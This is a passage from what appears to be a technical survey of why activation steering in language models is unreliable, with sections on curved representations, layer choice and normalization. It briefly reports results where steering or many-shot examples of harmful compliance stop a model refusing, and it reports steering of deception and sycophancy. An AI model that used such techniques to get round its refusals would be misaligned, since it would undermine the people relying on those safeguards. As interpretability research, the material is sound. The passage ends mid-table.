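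*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, examines whether the individual differences vary in length or in direction. Their lengths vary by a similar proportion for every behaviour. But differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which shortens the steering vector. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the individual differences are roughly equal in length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the first case and below 0.25 in the second.

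Braun concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. That is plausible, but disagreement among the differences doesn't establish it, because each difference also contains whatever distinguishes "A" from "B", with a sign that depends on the question. This part would lower the cosines even though it would cancel in the average and do no harm. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and it comes from one model and one layer.

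Braun also reports in the thesis that a linear classifier could separate the two kinds of answer even for behaviours that steered badly. This is little evidence that those behaviours were decodable, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifier. With 4,096 dimensions, the classifier could have separated them even if the labels were random.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) tests more directly whether different inputs need different vectors. It divides the activations for one behaviour, willingness to accept correction, into clusters and computes a steering vector for each. The cluster vectors differed substantially from the overall vector, though noise alone would produce some difference because each cluster contains fewer examples.

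### When the representation is curved

The best direction also varies between inputs when a variable's values lie along a curve. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. A probe can read the day perfectly from the two coordinates. But the vector from Thursday to Friday is the vector from Monday to Tuesday rotated by 154 degrees, so it points almost the opposite way. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday pushes the representation back towards Wednesday. The seven vectors for "one day later" average to zero.

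Moving in a straight line also takes the activation off the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, its distance from the center is 22% of the circle's radius, and no day of the week produces an activation there.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages and a second curve through the model's output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the first curve.

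Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The table shows how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve, and how far each kind of path took the outputs from that curve:

| Task | Match, straight distance | Match, distance along curve | Departure, straight path | Departure, curved path |
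|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the outputs and searched for activations that would make them change smoothly. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, though far from perfectly (for ages, R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line).

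Layer 28 is near the end of this 32-layer model, where activations may already resemble the output, so the match between the two curves is less surprising than it would be in a middle layer. Ordinary steering can also still work despite the curvature, because both paths end at the same activation and a straight step of the right length from the right starting point reaches it. Curvature becomes a problem when the step is too short or too long, or when the analyst applies one vector to inputs at different places on the curve.

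*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used a difference of means to steer a model whose predictions over numbers form a bell curve, moving the centre from 300 towards 700. Halfway, at 500, the predicted distribution had become much too wide. Steering along the fitted curve moved the centre while keeping the distribution's shape. Both studies needed the variable's values to fit their curves, whereas *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from the activations.

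### States that no prompt can produce

If a straight step leaves the region of normal activations, later layers receive inputs unlike any that occurred in training. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strong version of this, showing that under mild assumptions a steered activation has probability zero of exactly matching one produced by another prompt. Prompts are discrete, so the activations they produce are isolated points with gaps between them. The proof covers random vectors and differences of means. If an analyst designs a vector to match some other prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

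They also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activation. It recovered the original prompts exactly from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

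In another test, the prompt contained up to 64 examples of the model answering harmful requests, followed by a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the two methods seem to produce similar behaviour in different ways.

The theorem explains little about why steering fails. It concerns exact matches, so even a change of one millionth in a single coordinate would produce an activation that no prompt can reach. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. The vectors in their experiments steered successfully, although no prompt could reproduce the activations they created. This mismatch weakens any inference from a successful vector to what the network does with ordinary text.

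### Plateaus

A variable can also have no effect on a readout until it crosses a threshold. Suppose the output is max(0, s − 3) and s is currently 1. Adding 1 or 2 to s has no effect, but adding 4 raises the output to 2. The gradient at s = 1 is zero, so it doesn't show that a larger increase would work.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that in trained transformers, moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's changes the output very little at first, then a great deal within a short distance. Untrained networks don't show this pattern, and the transition becomes sharper with more training and in larger models.

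Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in six language models towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. They compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. Their model of the response is

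response = F(w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ)

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the network's sensitivities to them. If p = 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total length of the push matters. If p is larger, a push divided between two concepts has to go further than a push along one. They measured p at about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

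This is good evidence that the network treats some directions specially, but the effect is small. If all concepts are equally sensitive, an even mixture of k concepts needs a push k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a single concept does. At p = 2.4, the value for wealth and gender, that is 6% more for two concepts and 47% more for a hundred. A probe direction that mixes several concepts would need a somewhat larger push, but the mixing alone wouldn't make it fail. Differences between individual directions matter far more. By one measure, pushing along the most sensitive direction affected the output about 70 times as strongly as pushing along the least sensitive.

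Plateaus could explain some null results at low doses. The largest dose in *The Truth Was Never Gone* was 8.6% of the activation's length, which can rotate the activation by at most about 5 degrees. The rotation needed to leave a plateau depends on the model, the layer and the direction, so only larger doses could show whether a plateau explains the null result.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric account of when steering works. They moved activations around circles and measured how far the output of a block of layers moved in response. Natural activations sit in basins, regions where the layers shrink differences between activations. Two natural activations usually have a barrier between them, where the layers stretch those differences. Artificial activations with matching statistics usually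 have no such barrier. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin and activations from compliant answers into another. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

On this account, later layers shrink a push that leaves an activation in its starting basin, which is one way compensation could arise. The distance to the next basin also varies between inputs, so a fixed dose will be too small for some and too large for others. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing the dose for each activation so that it landed in the target basin. When steering from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than a fixed dose. The modest improvement suggests that the fixed dose was already adequate for most inputs in this task.

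### A fixed vector or every vector

Nonlinearity explains why one vector fails better than it explains why all vectors fail. If the readout is smooth and its gradient at input x is not zero, a small step of length α along the gradient changes the output by about

α‖g(x)‖

which is always positive. In the gating example, adding 2c to s instead of 2 raises the output by 2 on every input. An analyst who lets the vector depend on the input should therefore be able to steer. The exceptions are saturation and plateaus, where the gradient is close to zero and only a larger push will work.

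A successful gradient step, like a successful trained intervention, doesn't show that the network uses the decoded variable, because the gradient points towards whatever raises the output most. A more informative test keeps the probed direction v, or preferably its pattern, and computes its dot product with the gradient, v·g(x), separately for each input. Large values with mixed signs suggest gating or curvature, and the analyst can then look for the input property that determines the sign. If all the values are near zero, increasing the steering strength on individual inputs can reveal a plateau. If steering still has no effect at any strength that leaves the model coherent, a nonlinear readout is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

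In the medical study, a network computed changes that depended on the input. If it had learned them well, these changes should have overcome gating and curvature, but they raised accuracy by less than 3 points. So nonlinearity is probably not the main reason that steering fails to correct wrong answers.

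## The choice of layer and token position

A steering vector with a suitable direction and length can still fail if the analyst adds it at the wrong layer or token position. A 32-layer transformer processing a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, one for each layer and token. Analysts often steer where a probe is most accurate. High accuracy shows that the variable is present at that layer and token, but steering also requires a later computation to use it from there.

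### One variable in a four-layer transformer

Suppose a small transformer reads "The food was not good. Sentiment:" and has to continue with "positive" or "negative". Other prompts have "very" instead of "not", or "bad" instead of "good", and all four combinations are equally common. The sentiment s is the product of n, which is −1 for "not" and +1 for "very", and p, which is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Each layer does one thing:

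- Layer 1 copies n to the token "good".
- Layer 2 multiplies n by p at that token and adds the result, s, along a direction v.
- Layer 3 copies s to the colon, also along v.
- Layer 4 converts s at the colon into a push along another direction, u.

The output map then reads u at the colon and nothing else. An analyst who fits a direction at each layer and token, and steers with it there, gets these results:

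| After layer | Probe at "good" | Steering at "good" | Probe at the colon | Steering at the colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | No direction to add | Chance | No direction to add |
| 2 | Perfect | Works | Chance | No direction to add |
| 3 | Perfect | No effect | Perfect | Works |
| 4 | Perfect | No effect | Perfect | Works only along u |

After layer 1, the token "good" holds both n and p, but a linear probe can't multiply them, and the difference of means is zero. Adding v there would still work, because the residual stream would carry it forward to layer 3. Steering can therefore succeed before the network has computed the variable, but only with a direction that the analyst found at a later layer. In a real network, the layers in between might respond to v and distort it.

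Steering at "good" after layer 3 is too late, because layer 3 has already copied the original sentiment to the colon. A probe can still decode the sentiment perfectly at "good". After layer 4, the colon holds the sentiment along both v and u. A probe can use either direction, but if its weights lie mostly along v, steering with them does almost nothing.

### Tokens that later layers no longer read

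A language model predicts the next word from the final token's activation after the last layer and, as *InAttention* (2024) points out, discards the activations at all the other tokens. Steering them at that point can't change the next word, and in many tasks they stop affecting it well before the last layer.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the activations at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" when done in the earlier layers, but the models still answered "Rome" when it was done in roughly the last third. In the last 30% of layers, replacing the activations at all the earlier tokens with random vectors did not make the models' answers less accurate.

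The cutoff depends on the task and the model. In single-digit arithmetic, a fourth model tolerated random vectors only in the last 10% of layers. Mistral-7B needed its earlier tokens until almost the last layer when it had to find an answer in a paragraph.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a much sharper cutoff in Llama-3-8B, which can answer a three-digit addition with a single token. Yan took activations from one sum and put them into the run for another:

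| Layers | Replacing the last token | Replacing all the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Transfers the other answer 0% of the time | About 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | About 0% |

Removing attention from layer 17 onward reduced accuracy to about 0%, but removing it from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. Attention in layer 17 therefore completes the transfer of information to the last token. Steering the digits of the original numbers after that layer would not change the answer, even if a probe could read them perfectly.

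Choosing the right layer and token position isn't always enough. Yan also edited single digits of the answer at the last token in these later layers, by subtracting the direction for one digit and adding the direction for another. Directions computed from sums with one hundreds digit usually failed to edit the tens digit of sums with a different hundreds digit. Rotating the directions with a fitted map largely restored the effect.

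### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example in which probing and interchange point to different tokens at the same depth. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them. Such a network divides an image into patches, assigns each patch a token, and makes its prediction from an extra token called CLS. Huang and Chang fitted probes for the total count and tested the tokens by interchange between images with different counts.

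| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak, but rising | Changes the predicted count |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Changes the predicted count |

The middle-layer result for object tokens is surprising. One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. Copying the activation of A's token from the first image into the second changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although the second image already contained A. A's token must therefore have contained some information about the rest of the first image.

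Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS. Changing the value at CLS during this stage has no effect, because later layers keep adding information from the unchanged objects. By the final layers the transfer is over, so the object tokens no longer matter. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary, but it fits the abrupt transfer that Yan found.

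The probes' task was harder than the interchanges', which may explain part of the mismatch. A probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, while an interchange only had to change the network's prediction from one count to another. The copied information also seems to have been incomplete. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the shared object's activation raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3.

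### Where probing and steering peak

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared probing and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions in recordings or pictures, then tested the probes on text. For steering, they computed a difference-of-means vector at each layer, removed its overlap with the two largest principal components, and added the result at a relative dose of up to 12%. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the model's text expressed the intended emotion.

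| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering depth (0 to 1) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Before the comparison, Wang and colleagues decided to count decoding and steering as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart or their correlation across layers was below 0.30. In all three models, the peaks were at least that far apart, but the correlation was not below 0.30. Layers where emotion was easier to decode tended to be better for steering it, but the relationship was loose.

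The headline result is a 26-fold difference in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one:

| Layers steered | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 |

Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by about 7, and steering at four layers instead of one multiplies it by a further 3.6. Even the factor of 7 is very uncertain, because the intervals for the two single layers overlap and both include zero. The full sweep of 28 layers is better evidence that the choice of layer matters. It used 100 texts per layer for each emotion and dose, and joy rose by 0.194 at layer 18 but hardly at all at layers 25 to 27.

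Steering at layer 27 was unlikely to have much effect because it is the last layer, followed only by the final normalization and the output map. Steering there changes the scores of the same words in much the same way at every step, regardless of the text. Wang and colleagues propose that steering works best after the model has formed a representation of the emotion but before it selects particular words. Logit lens results support this, since words for the emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23.

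They also tried to predict the best steering layer from probe accuracy and the number of layers remaining:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, layers after L − τ)

The formula predicted the layer exactly for Qwen2.5-Omni, but was one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. Because both thresholds, θ and τ, were fitted separately to each model, the close predictions for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 are weak evidence for the formula.

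Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layers lie in a stable band between 0.48 and 0.74 of a model's depth, while the best probing layers are scattered. Three models are too few to show this, since three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. In MiniCPM, the order of the steering and probing peaks is reversed, but the model could hardly be steered. Adding the joy direction at four of its layers raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the location of its steering peak may be mostly noise.

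The layer where probe accuracy peaks can also be uninformative when accuracy is nearly flat across layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, which was the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer with nearly the best probe accuracy would therefore have worked for Qwen2.5-Omni, but not for MiniCPM, where probe accuracy peaked before the best steering layer.

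In other models, the gap is smaller or absent. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, steered Qwen3-4B towards options that pay off later. Probes were most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Steering still worked at later layers, but less well. At the same strength, it raised the score by 1.22 at layer 22 and by 0.70 at the latest layer in their main comparison. Activations usually grow in magnitude with depth, so the same steering strength is smaller relative to them at later layers, which may explain some of the decline.

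Probe accuracy can help identify the best layer to steer in one model but not in another. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried to reduce speech recognisers' errors by steering activations from one group of speakers towards another. For speakers' sex in Whisper, probe accuracy and the benefit of steering were uncorrelated across layers. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12.

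### When interchange works but steering doesn't

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested language models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. When asked who was leaving in the "promised" sentences, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct was right only 25% of the time, although a probe identified the right person 90% of the time.

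They then steered towards the right answer at the probe's best layer, using either the probe's weights or a difference of means. None of the 18 wrong answers changed at any strength up to 5 in either direction. The strongest steering did shift the scores, but towards whichever option the disturbance happened to raise.

Interchange did have an effect. Lu and colleagues copied activations at the two names and the verb from another sentence of the same type and language. The table shows how much more often this corrected an answer when the model had handled the other sentence correctly than when it hadn't:

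| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for interchange | Difference in correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Instruct | 16 | 26 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, Instruct | 17 | 27 | +0.19 |

Lu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later. They tried interchange only from the probe's best layer onward, so they could not have found an earlier peak. Layer 26 is also very near the end of a 28-layer model, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that other models had stopped using earlier tokens by that depth. The experiment used so few sentences that the result needs replication.

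Lu and colleagues didn't steer at layer 26, where interchange worked best, so they can't tell whether steering failed because of the layer or the direction. The probe may also have learned the wrong variable. When they tested probes on verbs absent from training, accuracy on "promised"-type sentences held up in the 14-billion-parameter model but fell by at least 30 points in the smaller ones. In those models, the probes had relied heavily on which verb the sentence contained.

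### Choosing the two layers separately

If reading and steering work best at different layers, an analyst can choose a layer for each. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For detection, they chose the earliest layer where a difference of means best separated training examples, as measured by cross-validated AUROC. For steering, they asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and measured

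effect = (steered − unsteered) / (transcripts with the behaviour − unsteered)

Each term is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The unsteered transcripts lack the behaviour, so an effect of 1 means steering changed the model's answer as much as the real behaviour would. Bajwa and Poesio chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect on training transcripts.

The table gives results on new kinds of data. The AUROC is for the best of five probes. The steering columns use the difference of means, scaled to move the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. An AI judge scored the model's own replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

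| Behaviour | Detection layer | AUROC | Steering layers | Effect on the yes-or-no answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 12 | 0.71 | 11–15 | +0.13 | 6.7 to 7.1 |
| Treating a situation as high-stakes | 20 | 0.77 | 6–10 | +0.72 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.88 | 6–10 | −0.92 | 1.0 to 9.4 |

For high-stakes situations, steering at layers chosen for their effect on the yes-or-no answer changed that answer a lot but hardly changed what the model wrote. For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The judge's score of 9.4 is also hard to interpret because the replies' coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2 out of 10.

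The measurement may favour early layers. For the yes-or-no question, the researchers steered only the transcript, and the model answered at a later token, so steering had to happen before attention carried the relevant information to that token. When the model wrote its own replies, they steered every token, so this limit didn't apply and later layers might have worked better. They didn't repeat the judged tests at the detection layers, so it isn't known how much choosing the steering layers separately helped.

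### How much a layer sweep can fix

Trying every layer can turn a negligible effect into a clear one, as it did for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni. It's much less likely to make steering towards correct answers work. The medical study and the ChainSearch study both varied the steering location, and neither found a reliable improvement. In the speech models, even the best settings reduced errors by less than 0.7 percentage points.

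Steering sometimes fails because of the direction rather than the layer. Bigelow and colleagues chose their steering layer by probe accuracy, but the probe's weights probably failed there because of their direction, since a difference of means worked at a single layer. There is more reason to try other layers in the robot experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, because they steered only at the earliest one.

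An analyst can test whether steering failed because of the place or the direction by replacing the whole activation at each layer and token with the one from another input. If this changes the output at the place where steering failed, the direction or steering strength is probably wrong. If it has no effect there but works elsewhere, the place was wrong. Replacing the activation at one token can still miss a variable that the network stores at several tokens.

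### Choosing the layer on the test data

A sweep creates a new risk, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. If 28 layers have no effect and their errors are independent, the best one will still appear, on average, to have an effect of about two standard errors. In the four-layer comparison by Wang and colleagues, the interval for layer 18 implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the best of 28 layers with no effect would show a rise of about 0.16.

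Their full sweep used more texts, which should reduce that figure to about 0.09. The best result for joy (0.194) is well above it, but the best results for anger (0.079) and sadness (0.040) are below it. This comparison is only a rough guide, since errors at neighbouring layers are probably similar and scores for anger and sadness may vary less than scores for joy.

Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings, most of them chosen because they had looked promising in earlier sweeps. In nine, the entire interval indicated fewer errors. They call these intervals descriptive and warn that the proportion of successes doesn't estimate how often steering works. McKenzie and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a steering layer because it gave favourable results could have biased their study, although they fixed the layer before their main ablation experiments.

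The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure the effect on another. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer on training data. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a separate validation set. It first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tests nine strengths from −2 to +2 at each of the nine layers around the best one. It chooses the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions, which guards against choosing a layer where any disturbance happens to favour the intended answer.

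## Normalization and the size of the intervention

Each layer of a transformer normalizes the residual stream before computing from it, which rescales the activation to a standard length. A push that looks large in raw numbers can therefore have little effect on what the next layer computes, and pushes in a few directions have none.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Most transformers use one of two formulas. LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in 2016, subtracts the mean μ of the activation's d coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation σ:

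LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ1) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here 1 is the vector of all ones, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the gains γ and the offsets β in training. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in 2019, leaves out the mean and the offsets:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm. Ignoring the learned parameters and ε, RMSNorm rescales h to length √d without changing its direction. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean μ from every component of h, then rescales the result in the same way.

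Only the layer's own computation uses the normalized copy:

h(next) = h + f(norm(h))

The stream itself keeps its length until a final normalization just before the output map.

### The direction that LayerNorm deletes

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) has mean 2, and subtracting the mean leaves (1, −1, 0). Adding 5 to each coordinate gives (8, 6, 7), which has mean 7 and also leaves (1, −1, 0). In a transformer that uses LayerNorm throughout, a push of any size along the all-ones direction therefore has no effect on any layer's computation or on the final output. A probe fitted to the raw stream could still decode a variable from that direction.

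LayerNorm's removal of the all-ones direction explains a steering failure only if the steering vector points mostly along that direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. An analyst can check by subtracting the vector's mean from each coordinate and measuring how much of its length remains. RMSNorm doesn't remove the all-ones direction. With either kind of normalization, though, a gain close to zero can nearly eliminate a coordinate from the layer's input.

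### Changing only the length

RMSNorm divides an activation by its root mean square, so multiplying the activation by a positive number doesn't change the output. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) for false statements and (6, 8) for true ones. A probe can separate them perfectly, and the difference of means is (3, 4). But adding (3, 4) to a false statement's activation only doubles it. RMSNorm's output stays the same, so the next layer computes the same thing.

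The extra length can still matter in later layers. The next layer adds the same f as before, but to a stream twice as long, so f changes the stream's direction less. Steering along the activation itself could therefore change the output by weakening the effect of what later layers add, even if none of them uses the variable.

### How a push competes with the rest of the activation

Suppose an analyst adds a push of length α at right angles to an activation of length L. The new length is √(L² + α²), so after normalization to length 1 the two parts are

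push = η / √(1 + η²), original activation = 1 / √(1 + η²)

where η = α/L is the relative dose. Some examples:

| Activation length | Push | Relative dose | Push after normalization | Original after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000% | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.9997 |

At small doses, the normalized push nearly equals the relative dose, so doubling the dose nearly doubles the normalized push. At large doses, it levels off. Raising the raw push from 100 to 1,000 increases the normalized push only from 0.707 to 0.995, while everything else in the activation shrinks to a seventh of its previous size. Past a relative dose of about 1, a stronger push mainly reduces the prompt's contribution to the activation.

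Some methods rescale the steered activation to its original length. This only restores the size of the residual stream relative to what later layers add to it, and doesn't change what the next layer computes.

### Activations grow with depth

The situation in the last row of the table is common because activations usually get longer from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a median activation length of 83 at layer 8 and 860 at layer 40, growing by an average of about 7.6% per layer. A push of length 20 is therefore a relative dose of 24% at layer 8 but 2.3% at layer 40.

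The residual stream is a running sum, so some growth in its norm is natural. Normalization may add to this growth, because a layer's contribution must be large relative to the stream to have much influence on later layers.

*How Far Can You Steer?* reports relative doses alongside its raw coefficients because the raw coefficients aren't comparable between layers or models, even when the steering vectors at a layer all have the same length.

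Relative dose predicted damage well in that study, which steered four models on seven behaviours. Steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 6.6% on average at settings chosen to keep scores on three standard benchmarks from falling by more than 3 percentage points. The underlying prediction loss had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative dose. The intended effect, however, depended on the direction. Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length barely changed it.

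### A few very large coordinates

Transformers often have massive activations, which are single coordinates far larger than the rest. They increase the norm of the activation vector, so normalization shrinks the remaining coordinates.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates of size 1, which gives it a length of 64. If one coordinate rises to 500, the length becomes 504, and normalization reduces each of the other coordinates from 1 to about 0.13. A steering vector of length 10 that is zero in the large coordinate falls from 16% of the activation's length to 2%.

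However, the ordinary coordinates have shrunk by the same factor, so the push is as strong relative to them as it was before. If those coordinates carry the information that matters, a relative dose of 2% understates how disruptive the push is. Two experiments with the same relative dose may therefore not be comparable if one model has much larger massive activations than the other.

Interventions on video generators support this account. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, changed the dominant massive coordinate in Wan2.1-1.3B, a model that turns noise into video over many steps. They changed it only at certain tokens, mainly those of the first frame and the top and bottom edges of later frames. They then measured how much the next block's attention and feedforward parts added to the stream at those tokens:

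| Massive coordinate | Attention contribution | Feedforward contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1.3 to 1.5 times normal | 1.3 to 1.5 times normal |
| Set to 2.5 times its largest value | 0.50 times normal | 0.52 times normal |

At the other tokens, feedforward contributions stayed close to normal, and attention contributions changed by about 10% or less. We would expect this from normalization, since the feedforward part works on each token separately while attention mixes tokens. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found massive activations in language models, but they tested only video models.

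If language models respond in the same way, a steering vector that includes a massive coordinate could increase or decrease a whole layer's contribution. The output would then change for reasons unrelated to the variable the analyst decoded.

### Two weak layers in a mathematics model

The most direct evidence that normalization can weaken a steering vector comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Its vectors came from reinforcement learning, which adjusted one vector at one layer to make correct answers to mathematics problems more likely, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at most layers worked well, but those at layers 23 and 24 did not. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

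| Layer of the vector | Random sampling | Always the most probable word |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |

The vectors at layers 23 and 24 seem to have steered the model in the right direction, but too weakly. The unsteered model scored 10.5 points lower with random sampling than when it always took the most probable word. With these two vectors, the gap was still 10.5 and 12.3 points. It was only 1.6 and 2.6 points with the vectors at layers 22 and 25, which evidently made the model put more probability on its top choice.

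To find the cause, the researchers trained new vectors at each point between the feedforward parts of layers 24 and 25. Performance largely recovered when they added the vector after layer 25's first normalization. They conclude that this normalization had been limiting the vector's effect.

That shows where the problem occurs but not why. The paper calls the step LayerNorm, but Qwen2.5 models use RMSNorm, which doesn't remove the all-ones direction, so that removal can't be the cause. Small gains or a few massive coordinates could be, but the paper tests neither. The intervention may also have been too small. Training started each vector at zero and put no penalty on its length, so the vector could have grown to compensate, but perhaps not quickly enough.

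Moving the vector also changes where it goes, not just its scale. A vector added after the normalization enters only layer 25's attention, whereas one added before it also stays in the residual stream for later layers. The vector at layer 22 worked well even though its effects had to pass through the same normalization, perhaps because layers 23 and 24 had already transformed them. The study's second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no comparable drop at any middle layer.

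### What happens as the dose increases

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how a model's predictions should change as steering gets stronger. They began with a simplified model without normalization, in which each prompt has its own activation and a linear map turns it into logits. They assumed this model had learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly and steered it with a difference of means.

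For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after prompts that express the concept, minus its average after prompts that don't. In this model, adding α times the difference of means raises the logit of z by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for every word. The new probability is therefore

p(z | α) ∝ p(z) exp(αM(z))

The logarithm of this probability changes with α at the rate

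M(z) − (average of M over the model's current predictions)

As α grows, the model favours words with high M, so the average rises. A word's probability increases while its own M is above the average and falls once the average has passed it. Here is an invented example with three words, steering towards joy:

| Steering strength α | "joy" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) | "joy" or "happy" |
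|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
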